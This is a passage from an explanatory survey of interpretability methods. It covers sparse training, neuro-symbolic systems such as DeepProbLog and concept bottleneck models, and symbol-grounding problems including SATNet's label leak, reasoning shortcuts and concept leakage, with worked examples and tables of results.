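Sparse training helped, and its advantage grew as the test became stricter. Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they differ only in sparsity. But at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models did not reliably pass the test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that the great majority of weights have an explanation, but that majority includes all the weights that are 0. Their rules can refer only to nearby words, so some of the weights that failed may have explanations that the rules cannot express. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, without explaining what it does.

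### From sparse models back to dense ones

Gao would rather use sparse models to explain existing models than to replace them. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he calls the need to train a new model "a downside of our approach", but accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small translating networks between their layers. They changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second task, about whether a line of code should end in a colon.

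Another approach is to make an existing model sparser by training it further. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this for the attention layers and compares the circuits in GPT-2, an early language model, before and after the extra training. The circuits overlapped only in part, because the training had reorganised some of the computation. The sparser model may be easier to interpret, but it does not fully explain the original.

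Several studies in 2026 looked for kinds of sparsity that require less computing. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many neurons can be active at once instead of how many connections they have. Its main model scored 0.866 on an automated measure of how well descriptions fit its neurons, and making the layers moderately wider could compensate for very strict limits. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) uses a mixture of experts to reduce the amount of computing. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) treats the experts in existing models as the units to interpret, and finds that a short description can capture what an expert does, though not perfectly. This approach would require the least extra computing, because developers already build such models for efficiency.

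Removing connections has not yet worked at a large scale. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes models trained to choose steps in computer-checked proofs. The models have about 416 million weights, but 90% are set to 0, and the remaining 42 million or so are within the range that Gao and colleagues had reached. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reports that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

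## Neuro-symbolic systems: learned perception joined to explicit rules, from 2018

Sparse training makes a network's circuits smaller, but people still have to work out what each unit stands for. In a neuro-symbolic system, a designer decides in advance what certain outputs of the network mean and connects them to hand-written rules. KBANN did something similar in the 1990s by turning rules into starting weights, but training then changed those weights and made the rules less distinct. The newer systems described here keep the rules as formulas or program code outside the network, where gradient descent cannot alter them.

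How much of the finished system a person can read depends on what the rules do after training. They may have no further role, compute the answer, or only check a network's answer.

### Rules as a training penalty

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, used rules only during training. Their method applies to networks whose outputs are probabilities. For a rule α, the semantic loss is, up to a constant factor,

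L(α, p) = −log Σ Π pᵢ Π (1 − pᵢ).

The sum runs over every combination of true and false outputs that satisfies the rule. For each combination, the first product covers the true outputs and the second covers the false ones. The sum is therefore the probability of satisfying the rule if each output is independently true or false at random. Training adds this loss, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the ordinary error.

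Suppose a network estimates the probability that a traffic light is red and, separately, the probability that it is green, and a rule requires exactly one of the two. If the network gives red 0.9 and green 0.6, the probability of red alone is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and that of green alone is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The probability of satisfying the rule is their sum, 0.42, and the loss is −ln 0.42 = 0.87. If training lowers green to 0.1, the sum rises to 0.82 and the loss falls to 0.20. A network that gives red 0.1 and green 0.9 also has a loss of 0.20, even if the light is red, because the rule does not determine which colour is right.

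In one test, a network had to find the shortest path between two points on a small grid with some connections missing. Adding semantic loss raised the share of its answers on new grids that were valid paths from 7% to 70%, and the share that were completely correct from 6% to 29%. But the other 30% still broke a rule the network had been trained to follow. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that a penalty makes a network more likely to follow a rule but does not guarantee that it will on future inputs.

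The finished network is also no easier to interpret. It contains no separate copy of the rule, so someone who wants to know why it drew an invalid path can only inspect its weights. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), a review of 273 studies, lists this as a general limitation of rules in the training loss, because they address compliance and do not reveal the network's internal mechanism.

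### Rules that compute the answer

*DeepProbLog* (2018) introduced a programming language of the same name in which the rules run every time the system gives an answer. It extends ProbLog, an older language in which a programmer assigns probabilities to facts. In DeepProbLog, a neural network can supply these probabilities.

The standard example is a two-line program that adds two handwritten digits. One line uses a neural network to assign each image a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. The other defines the sum of two images as the sum of the digits they show. Suppose the network assigns the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 1 and 0.2 of being a 7, and the second a probability of 0.9 of being a 2 and 0.1 of being a 3.

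| First digit | Second digit | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| 7 | 2 | 9 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| 7 | 3 | 10 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |

The system answers 3. If several pairs gave the same sum, the program would add up their probabilities.

Each training example consists of two digit images and their sum, without labels for the individual digits. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019), an extended account of the language, explains how the sum can still train the digit recogniser. The loss is −log P, where P is the probability the program gives to the correct sum. The program computes P by multiplying and adding the network's digit probabilities, so it can also compute the derivative of P with respect to each of them. It passes these derivatives to the network, which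 backpropagates them to its weights as usual.

If the correct sum in the example is 9, only 7 and 2 fit. Training therefore raises the probability that the first image is a 7 and lowers the probability that it is a 1, as if someone had labelled the images 7 and 2.

Sums are less informative at the start of training, when the network gives every digit a probability of about 0.1. A sum of 0 still identifies both digits as 0, and a sum of 18 both as 9. A sum of 1 narrows each image down to 0 or 1. But the network learns nothing yet from a sum of 9, because ten pairs fit it and each digit is equally likely in either place. Once the network recognises a few digits from the easy sums, it can learn from the others too.

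Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary network that chose directly among the 19 possible sums. The table gives both systems' accuracy on new pairs.

| Training pairs | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |

The rule helps most when data are scarce, though DeepProbLog's results varied widely between runs with 300 pairs. After a small change to the program, the same recogniser added two-digit numbers with 93.4% accuracy without further training.

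The digits also let a person trace an error. Suppose the images show a 7 and a 2, but the system answers 3. A person can see from the digit probabilities that the recogniser mistook the 7 for a 1 and that the addition was right. If the person sets the first digit to 7, the program gives 9 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. A mistake in the rule, such as multiplying instead of adding, would be visible in the code. The ordinary network has no intermediate result that a person could check or correct.

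All this assumes that the recogniser labels sevens as "7". Training on sums encourages this only indirectly, and a network can sometimes satisfy the rules with symbols that mean something else, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

### A program that answers questions about pictures

The same approach works for longer chains of reasoning. In *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (2018), Kexin Yi and colleagues described a system that answers questions about computer-generated pictures of simple objects. One network turns the picture into a table of objects. Another turns the question into a short program, which a conventional executor runs on the table.

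Suppose the table lists a large red sphere, a small red cube, a small blue cube and a large red cylinder. For the question "How many cubes have the same colour as the large sphere?", the program could run as follows:

1. Find the large sphere.
2. Look up its colour, which is red.
3. Select all red objects, which leaves the sphere, one cube and the cylinder.
4. Keep only the cubes, which leaves one object.
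5. Count the result, which gives 1.

If the answer is wrong, a person can check whether the error is in the table describing the picture or in the program representing the question. The system answered 99.8% of the questions correctly on CLEVR, the standard test of this kind, so the explicit program did not make it inaccurate.

But CLEVR suits this design unusually well. Its objects have three shapes, eight colours, two sizes and two materials, so there are only 96 kinds of object and a designer can list every property that matters, which nobody can do for ordinary photographs. Stan and colleagues report that systems with built-in symbolic reasoning often match ordinary networks on artificial tests, but some lose a few percentage points of accuracy on less constrained real-world data.

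### Concept bottlenecks and corrections by people

For many tasks, people can name the relevant concepts but cannot write an exact rule for combining them. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) let a network learn how to combine them as well. One part of the model, g, predicts named concepts from an image x, and another part, f, predicts the answer from those concepts alone, so the whole model is f(g(x)). Unlike DeepProbLog, it needs training examples with labelled concepts.

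"Concept Bottleneck Models" tested this approach on two tasks. In one, the model graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. In the other, it sorted photographs of birds into 200 species, using 112 concepts such as whether the wings are black.

Koh and colleagues trained the models in three ways. In the independent version, f learns from the true concept values. In the sequential version, it learns from the values that g predicts. In the joint version, both parts learn together and minimise

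error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts,

where λ sets how much the concepts count. In the table, the X-ray error is the root mean square error, which is roughly the typical distance from the correct grade.

| Model | X-ray error | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

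The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on birds by two to seven percentage points. However, when each bird species had one kind of background in training and another in the test, the bottleneck models misclassified 48 to 50% of the birds, compared with 63% for the ordinary network.

Koh and colleagues also tried to find the bird concepts in an ordinary network after training. Their simple detectors were wrong about 9% of the time, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. This is evidence for building concepts in from the start, at least when people already know which ones they need.

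The main attraction is that people can correct a concept. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a flaw in the image for a bone spur, she can change the value for that concept, and the model recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. On X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models also became much more accurate, but only after several groups of concepts were corrected.

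The benefit of correcting concepts depended on how the model was built. The independent version gained the most, probably because its second part had learned from true concept values. In one joint model that gave the concepts too little weight, inserting the true values made the grades slightly less accurate, so the rest of the model was not using the unit labelled "bone spur" purely as a measure of bone spurs. Corrections also helped less when the researchers made f a single linear layer, which is easier to read, and they could not explain why.

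The simulated corrections were also never wrong. Koh and colleagues therefore call their bird results optimistic and say that careful studies with people are still necessary. For *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023), Katherine Collins and colleagues collected concept labels from people who could say how sure they were. They found that models trained on labels that express no uncertainty can handle uncertain corrections poorly. Training on uncertain labels may help.

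*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), which uses the same bird photographs, reports that a classifier given the true concepts identifies only about 37% of the birds, whereas concept bottleneck models typically exceed 70%. Their concept scores must therefore carry information that the concept names do not express, a problem called concept leakage. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept values, which may contribute to the leakage because a network could recognise the species first and infer the concepts from it.

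### What the explanation leaves out

Marra and colleagues consider neuro-symbolic models interpretable by design if the symbolic reasoning is not too complex and the symbols mean the same thing in the network as in the rules. A person can then follow how each symbol contributes to the answer. This explanation is faithful to the symbolic step because it describes the calculation the system actually performs, but it does not cover how the network produced the symbols.

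In the digit example, a reader can trace the answer back only as far as the recogniser's output, "1 with probability 0.8". The program doesn't show whether the recogniser missed the top bar of the 7, reacted to its slant or did something else. The program has two lines, while the recogniser has about 44,000 weights, going by its published layer sizes. The driving network with 19 neurons also had a small readable part and a large opaque one. DeepProbLog is easier to follow because the values passed between its two parts have names, but understanding the recogniser still requires post-hoc methods.

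Yang (2026) accepts this division in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* and proposes that language models pass through several readable checkpoints before they act. Designers fix in advance what kind of value each checkpoint holds, and an opaque network fills in the value. In a system that handles refunds, for example, a person could inspect and change the amount before the customer receives it.

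Yang thinks it is infeasible to make a whole language model readable, because the model relies on superposition to store so many concepts. That argument looks weaker now that Cammarata and others have found most single neurons readable. Yang acknowledges that the proposal also has a practical problem. Most existing neuro-symbolic models combine a small network with rules for one narrow task, and people cannot write by hand a symbolic system that covers everything a language model can discuss. The Cyc project, which has tried to collect general knowledge in symbolic form since the 1980s, shows how hard this is.

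### Checking the work of an opaque model

A checker avoids part of this problem because it only handles the finished output. In *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026), Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev describe how this could work in drug manufacturing. When something goes wrong in production, a language model classifies it as minor, major or critical. A rule-based program checks that the answer is one of these three words and that "critical" leads to a report to the authorities. If the answer fails, the model has to try again.

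The rules can guarantee that the model skips no required step, but they cannot check whether a problem it calls minor really is minor. Rombach and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which simple checks on the form of an answer are reliable but catch little, while formal methods alone cannot perform the checks people most want, such as whether a proposed measure removes the cause of a problem.

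Mathematics is different because rules can check the content of a proof as well. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in such detail that a small program can check every step. The check works the same way whether a person, a neural network or a random search wrote the proof. Marra and colleagues name AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for mathematical problems, as a prominent example of combining neural networks with explicit rules.

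In November 2026, a startup called Physical Superintelligence used AI to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how many fewer times quantum computers have to read their input than ordinary ones. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the company's research system found the proof on the third day of a run, using an Anthropic model that is not publicly available. Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a certificate from Lean and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

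People can be sure that the proof is correct and understand why the theorem is true, even though the network that found the proof is opaque. The proof does not record what else the model tried, or what in its weights led it to this argument. Lean only certifies that the steps are valid, so experts had to read the proof to understand it.

The certificate applies to the theorem as written in Lean. If that version differs from the conjecture people had in mind, the proof can be correct without proving the conjecture. Marra and colleagues make the general point that neuro-symbolic guarantees are only as good as the formal description of what people want.

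### The cost of exact reasoning

Systems like DeepProbLog have to consider every combination of symbols that could lead to an answer. The general form of this calculation, weighted model counting, takes each combination of true and false facts that makes a statement true, multiplies the probabilities within it and adds up the results.

In an example from Manhaeve and colleagues, a burglary has a probability of 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2, and either sets off an alarm. Mary hears the alarm with probability 0.5 and calls if she does. She calls in three of the eight possible combinations of burglary, earthquake and hearing.

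| Burglary | Earthquake | Mary hears the alarm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09 |

The probability of a call is therefore 0.14. Thirty facts instead of three would give more than a billion combinations. Exact weighted model counting is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula. Nobody knows an efficient method that works for all formulas.

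DeepProbLog saves time by compiling the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications. To add probabilities correctly, it has to split the formula into cases that cannot overlap. Here, the alarm goes off if there is a burglary, or if there is an earthquake but no burglary, which gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. Multiplying this by 0.5 gives the same 0.14 as before, without listing all the combinations. The program can reuse the circuit when the network supplies new probabilities. Single-digit addition needs only 19 circuits, one for each possible sum.

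Building the circuits is the slow part. In experiments by Manhaeve and colleagues, preparing an example took 0.01 seconds for single-digit addition and 1.3 seconds for a simplified game of poker, while running the network and the finished circuit took 0.002 and 0.05 seconds respectively. For some formulas, the circuit grows exponentially. The amount of computation depends heavily on the problem's structure. Two handwritten four-digit numbers allow 100 million combinations of digits, but a program that adds column by column and passes on the carry never needs to list them.

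Marra and colleagues reject the general claim that neuro-symbolic systems cannot scale, and describe several ways to avoid the full calculation. A program can sample some of the combinations, stop early with guaranteed upper and lower limits on the result, or train another network to estimate the result. The last option could undermine interpretability. If that network also replaces the rules when the system is in use, the only step people could read becomes opaque too.

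### Do people understand these systems better?

Supporters often present interpretability as a main advantage of neuro-symbolic systems. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) call these systems the most promising path for applications with needs such as explainability. Literature reviews are less encouraging.

Colelough and Regli (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI in 2024*, found that 44 of the 158 publications they sorted by topic, or 28%, dealt with explainability. This suggests that interpretability was not the main concern of most research in the field, though it doesn't measure what share of the systems people can understand.

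Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, graded the systems in 191 studies on whether a person can read what the network passes to the symbolic part and whether the system's decision process is explicit. They rated 74 low, 110 medium-low and only seven higher. They graded strictly, placing one system in the lowest group because a network extracts concepts such as colour and shape in a way nobody can inspect, even though the system then applies explicit rules to those concepts. The grades therefore confirm how common opaque perception is, but they are weak evidence of how useful the readable part is to people.

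Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, criticise researchers for often introducing new methods with artificial tasks that suit those methods particularly well. They therefore compare systems on real-world data where they can, with mixed results. A system that checks claims by building readable proofs was clearly less accurate than its black-box competitor. Another, which learns rules for finding relationships in documents, did better than its competitor on one standard test and about as well on others.

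Stan and colleagues found that studies with human subjects are scarce, and recommend including them when the stakes are high. Controlled experiments on readable models in general can fill some of the gap, but they did not test complete neuro-symbolic systems.

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Isaac Lage and colleagues gave people sets of logical rules and tasks such as working out what the rules would recommend. People took longer when the rules were more complex, and new intermediate concepts slowed them most. This is awkward for neuro-symbolic systems, which rely on intermediate concepts to make their reasoning readable. Such concepts may still be worth the extra time if people already know them, as radiologists know bone spurs.

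The bird models have 112 concepts, and Vikram Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded from their experiments in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023) that explanations with more than 32 concepts are much less useful in practice.

People who can predict a model's output may still fail to notice when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Some participants saw how the formula worked, while others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a formula with few features were better at predicting its output. But people who could see the formula were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. If the same happens with neuro-symbolic systems, a radiologist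 who sees ten concept values and a clear calculation might overlook an obviously wrong value.

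## Whether learned symbols mean what their labels say, from 2019

The digit-adding program's explanations make sense only if its network uses the symbol "7" for sevens, although nobody labels the digits. Connecting symbols to what they stand for is called the symbol grounding problem. It became a practical issue in AI through a dispute over a system called SATNet.

### SATNet and the leaked labels

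SATNet is a neural network layer that learns logical rules from examples. In 2019 its inventors reported that it had learned Sudoku from 9,000 puzzles paired with their solutions. When the puzzles were given as numbers, it solved 98.3% of new ones. When the starting digits were handwritten images, which a convolutional network had to read first, the system solved 63.2%. It seemed to have learned to read digits and play Sudoku at the same time, from solved puzzles alone. The paper received an honourable mention for best paper at a leading machine learning conference.

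Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2023) found in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, first presented in 2020, that SATNet's published code had accidentally given the network the digit labels. The code computed the error over all 81 cells of the solved puzzle. The correct digits for the empty cells help the system learn the rules, but the correct digit for a cell that already holds an image is that image's label.

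When Chang and colleagues left those cells out of the error, SATNet solved 0% of the visual puzzles, and its digit reader never did better than chance. The version that took numbers as input worked as well as before. Even with the leaked labels, eight of ten training runs failed completely. In the two that succeeded, the network learned to read digits before it began to solve puzzles.

Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, later reached full accuracy on the visual version without leaked labels. They added a stage of self-supervised training, in which a network learns from unlabelled images.

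SATNet's problem was easy to notice once the leak was gone, because the system then solved no puzzles. A problem is harder to notice when a network does its task perfectly with symbols that mean the wrong thing, which can also happen.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) introduced the term "reasoning shortcut" for this. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), Marconato, Vergari and colleagues define it as a way of assigning concepts to inputs that fits the training answers as well as possible but does not match the true concepts.

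In an extreme example from Marra and colleagues, a network sees three handwritten digits and learns only that the first two must add up to the third. If it calls every image 0, the rule always holds because 0 + 0 = 0, so the training error is as low as it can be.

The correct reading fits as well as calling every digit 0, and no third reading fits if the network reads each image separately, always gives the same digit the same name, and trains on every sum up to 9. Zeros must be called 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. If the network calls ones k, it must call twos 2k because 1 + 1 = 2, threes 3k because 1 + 2 = 3, and so on up to 9k for nines. No name can exceed 9, so k is either 1, which gives the correct reading, or 0, which gives the shortcut. Both readings give the same training error, but the shortcut is easier to learn because the network can ignore the images.

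Marconato, Vergari and colleagues describe a more dangerous case. A car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and its network reports a red light whenever either is present. In the last column of the table, the same network is used in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians.

| On the road | Network reports | Car, ordinary rule | Ambulance, emergency rule |
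|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | nothing | go (correct) | go (correct) |
| Red light | red light | stop (correct) | go (correct) |
| Pedestrian | red light | stop (correct) | go (wrong) |
| Both | red light | stop (correct) | go (wrong) |

The car makes no mistakes, so testing its driving under the ordinary rule could not reveal the problem. Someone who looked up why it had stopped for a pedestrian would find "red light" as the reason, even on a road without traffic lights. The symbolic step did use that reason, but it misdescribes what was on the road.

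### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues found a way to count a task's shortcuts before training a network. They list every combination of true concepts in the training data and consider the possible relabellings, each of which replaces every combination with another or leaves it as it is. They keep only the relabellings for which the rules still give the right answer every time. The one that changes nothing is the correct reading, and all the others are shortcuts.

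Of the four combinations in the driving table, only "neither" means go, so it has to stay as it is. The other three all mean stop, so each can be relabelled as any of the three. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 relabellings, of which 26 are shortcuts. In general, a group of M combinations with the same answer multiplies the number of relabellings by M to the power of M. If the car also needs a green light before it may go, seven of the eight combinations mean stop, and the number of shortcuts rises to 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542.

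This calculation assumes that every input shows its concepts unambiguously, that every combination of concepts leads to exactly one answer, and that the network is flexible enough to learn any relabelling. A designer can break the last assumption. For the XOR of two handwritten bits, a network that reads both images together has 15 shortcuts. If it has to read each image separately with the same recogniser, only one shortcut remains, which swaps 0 and 1.

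Perfect accuracy cannot rule out any of these shortcuts, because the count includes only relabellings that get every answer right. More data helps only if it contains new combinations. In their overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025, revised August 2026), Marconato, Morettin and colleagues give the example of a network trained on just two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut. The network must read the 5 correctly to get 5 + 5 = 10. With 5 fixed, 4 + 5 = 9 fixes the 4 and 5 + 3 = 8 fixes the 3, and 3 + 2 = 5 then fixes the 2. In the driving example, the data already contain every combination, and all 26 shortcuts remain.

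A network doesn't always learn a shortcut when its task allows one. To find out how often it happens, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained digit-adding systems on all possible pairs of digits and examined 30 of each kind that fitted the data almost perfectly. When one network processed both digits together, shortcuts appeared in 97% of the DeepProbLog systems, 83% of the systems trained with semantic loss, and all of the Logic Tensor Networks, which reason with degrees of truth. No system learned a shortcut when the network processed each digit separately.

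That is reassuring for the original digit-adding program, because it reads each image separately. If its training data include two sevens with the sum 14, it can get that sum right only by labelling a seven as 7, and the same argument works for every other digit.

For DeepProbLog and similar systems, a count of zero reasoning shortcuts guarantees that a perfectly fitted model has learned the right concepts. Counting by hand soon becomes impractical, so *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced a program that counts them exactly for small tasks and approximately for larger ones. In 2026 Akihiro Takemura and colleagues published a procedure that checks whether a task's rules allow only one reading.

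### Good answers, poor concepts

Bortolotti and colleagues also compared how well several systems predicted answers and concepts. In one task, the systems added two digits after training only on pairs in which both digits were even or both were odd. In another, they decided whether pictures of coloured shapes followed the same pattern. The third task used computer-generated traffic scenes. The scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. The concept bottleneck model also received a small number of concept labels.

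| System | Digits: answers | Digits: concepts | Shapes: answers | Shapes: concepts | Traffic: answers | Traffic: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Logic Tensor Network | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

In the digit task, DeepProbLog almost always gave the correct sum while misidentifying the digits, and it used only about half of the ten digit names. A person checking its reasoning would see correct arithmetic applied to the wrong digits. The bottleneck model learned better concepts but answered poorly in the shapes and traffic tasks, probably because its single linear layer could not express the rules.

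Bortolotti and colleagues chose these tasks because they have shortcuts, so the scores do not measure how common the problem is elsewhere. But the problem also occurs with real dashcam images. On a dataset of these images with 21 concepts, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues found that DeepProbLog scored 0.71 for actions and 0.39 for concepts.

When Bortolotti and colleagues switched the traffic task to emergency rules, DeepProbLog's answer score fell from 0.80 to 0.62, and the Logic Tensor Network's fell from 0.82 to 0.72. Misread concepts are a likely cause, but perhaps not the only one. The score of a classifier built on CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text, also fell, from 0.90 to 0.81, although the classifier has no explicit rules to switch.

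### Concept leakage

A concept can also carry more information than its name suggests. In a concept bottleneck model, the final layer usually receives a score between 0 and 1 for each concept, instead of a plain yes or no. Suppose a model has to tell crows from ravens and its only concept is "black wings". Both birds have black wings, so the true concept is useless for this task. But the network could learn to give crows a score of 0.93 and ravens a score of 0.97, and the final layer could calculate

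100 × (score − 0.95),

which is −2 for crows and +2 for ravens. The model would identify every bird correctly, and its concept would be right every time too, since both scores clearly mean yes. Comparing concept accuracy with answer accuracy therefore does not reveal leakage.

This makes the explanation misleading, because "black wings" cannot be the reason for choosing a raven over a crow. It also means that an accurate correction can make the model's answer wrong. If a person looks at a crow, sees that its wings are black and sets the score to exactly 1, the formula gives +5 and the model changes its answer to raven.

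Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). Their model had two concepts, "this is a 4" and "this is a 5", and had to tell odd digits from even ones in images of the other eight digits. Both concepts are false for every image, so a model that used only their true values could only guess. Using its scores for the concepts instead, the model did better than chance. The audit of bird photographs in the previous section points to the same effect in typical bottleneck models.

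An obvious remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the final layer. In the example, crows and ravens would then have the same scores, which accurately reflects the model's concepts but leaves it unable to tell the two birds apart. The designer would have to add a concept that distinguishes them, such as tail shape.

Training the final layer on true concept values, as in Koh and colleagues' independent models, keeps it from learning to exploit small differences between scores. But neither this nor rounding the scores helps if the network infers the concepts from the species, as it may with the bird photographs, because even the rounded scores together then identify the species.

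Models that learn their final layer can take shortcuts by misreading the concepts, learning the wrong rule for combining them, or both. Marconato and colleagues report in their overview that these joint shortcuts can vastly outnumber ordinary ones. Concept labels can make the concepts accurate without ensuring that the model learns the right rule.

### Labels, reconstruction and extra tasks

The most direct remedy for reasoning shortcuts is to label some concepts. Another is reconstruction, in which a second network has to redraw the input from the concepts and some information about style. This would rule out calling every digit 0, since the second network could not redraw a 7 from a 0, but it does not rule out swapping the names of two digits, because the second network can learn the swapped names. A third remedy, entropy regularisation, pushes the first network to use all concept names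 about equally often.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested these remedies on adding pairs of even or odd digits. They trained the systems on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, and every system read the digits separately. The table gives the F1 score for the digits.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Reconstruction | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
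| Entropy | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.539 |
| Digit labels | 0.001 | 0.215 | 0.002 |
| Reconstruction and labels | 0.019 | 0.615 | 0.002 |
| Entropy and labels | 0.880 | 0.415 | 0.986 |
| All three | 0.962 | 0.472 | 0.985 |

No single remedy was enough for any system. Labels and entropy together nearly solved the problem for two of the three systems. The systems with semantic loss benefited less, perhaps because a separate neural layer predicts their answers. Without a remedy, they scored 0.993 on the sums and 0.002 on the digits.

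On the real dashcam images, concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 0.39 to 0.61 but lowered its action score from 0.71 to 0.68. Some labels for turning left were wrong, which made those concepts harder to learn.

Labelling can also take a lot of work. In the worst case, excluding every shortcut requires labelled examples of every combination of concepts, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have 2²¹ combinations, or about 2.1 million. In 2025 Luca Andolfi and Eleonora Giunchiglia proposed a method that needs only a few labelled examples of each concept and compares new inputs with them. According to the overview, it prevented shortcuts on artificial tasks with digits, shapes and simple 3D scenes, but not on the dashcam images. The method works only if examples of the same concept end up close together inside the network.

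Training on several tasks together can reduce the number of shortcuts without concept labels. If the network in the driving example has to satisfy both the car's rule and the ambulance's, a red light alone means stop for the car and go for the ambulance. No other combination gives that pair of answers, so a red light alone can no longer be swapped with a pedestrian. Only a pedestrian alone and a pedestrian with a red light remain interchangeable, and the number of shortcuts falls from 26 to 3.

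In an experiment with three pairs of digits, DeepProbLog scored 0.000 for the digits when it learned only addition and 0.376 when it learned only multiplication. When it learned both, it scored 0.998, and the other two systems scored at least 0.983.

But the extra tasks need their own correct answers, and it is not always obvious which tasks will help. A network trained on the two sums from earlier, 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, and on the matching products could still swap 4 with 5 and 2 with 3, because neither sums nor products depend on the order of the numbers. The overview's claim that adding products leaves only the correct reading is therefore wrong. Nobody yet has an efficient general method for designing tasks that remove all shortcuts.

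### Letting several networks disagree

When a shortcut cannot be removed, it would help to know which concepts it affects. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) train several networks on the same task and push them towards different shortcuts. Each network must answer accurately, but their predictions can differ for any concept the task does not determine. Averaging their outputs therefore gives low confidence for the concepts on which they differ.

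For example, one network might call both pedestrians and red lights "red light", while another calls both "pedestrian". When a pedestrian appears, the average is 0.5 for each concept, so a user knows not to trust either. If both networks recognise green lights, the average for "green light" stays at 1 when one appears. The combined system still stops correctly for pedestrians and red lights, because both networks lead to the same action.

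A single network usually cannot express this kind of doubt. If it estimates the two concepts independently and gives each a probability of 0.5, the chance that neither is present is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the rule would give a 25% chance that the car may go. In 2025 Emile van Krieken and colleagues proved that networks that assume independence cannot represent their shortcuts properly under most rules. Their later system, NeSyDM, drops this assumption and needs only one network. According to the overview, it matches or improves on BEARS at estimating confidence and at predicting concepts in new conditions.

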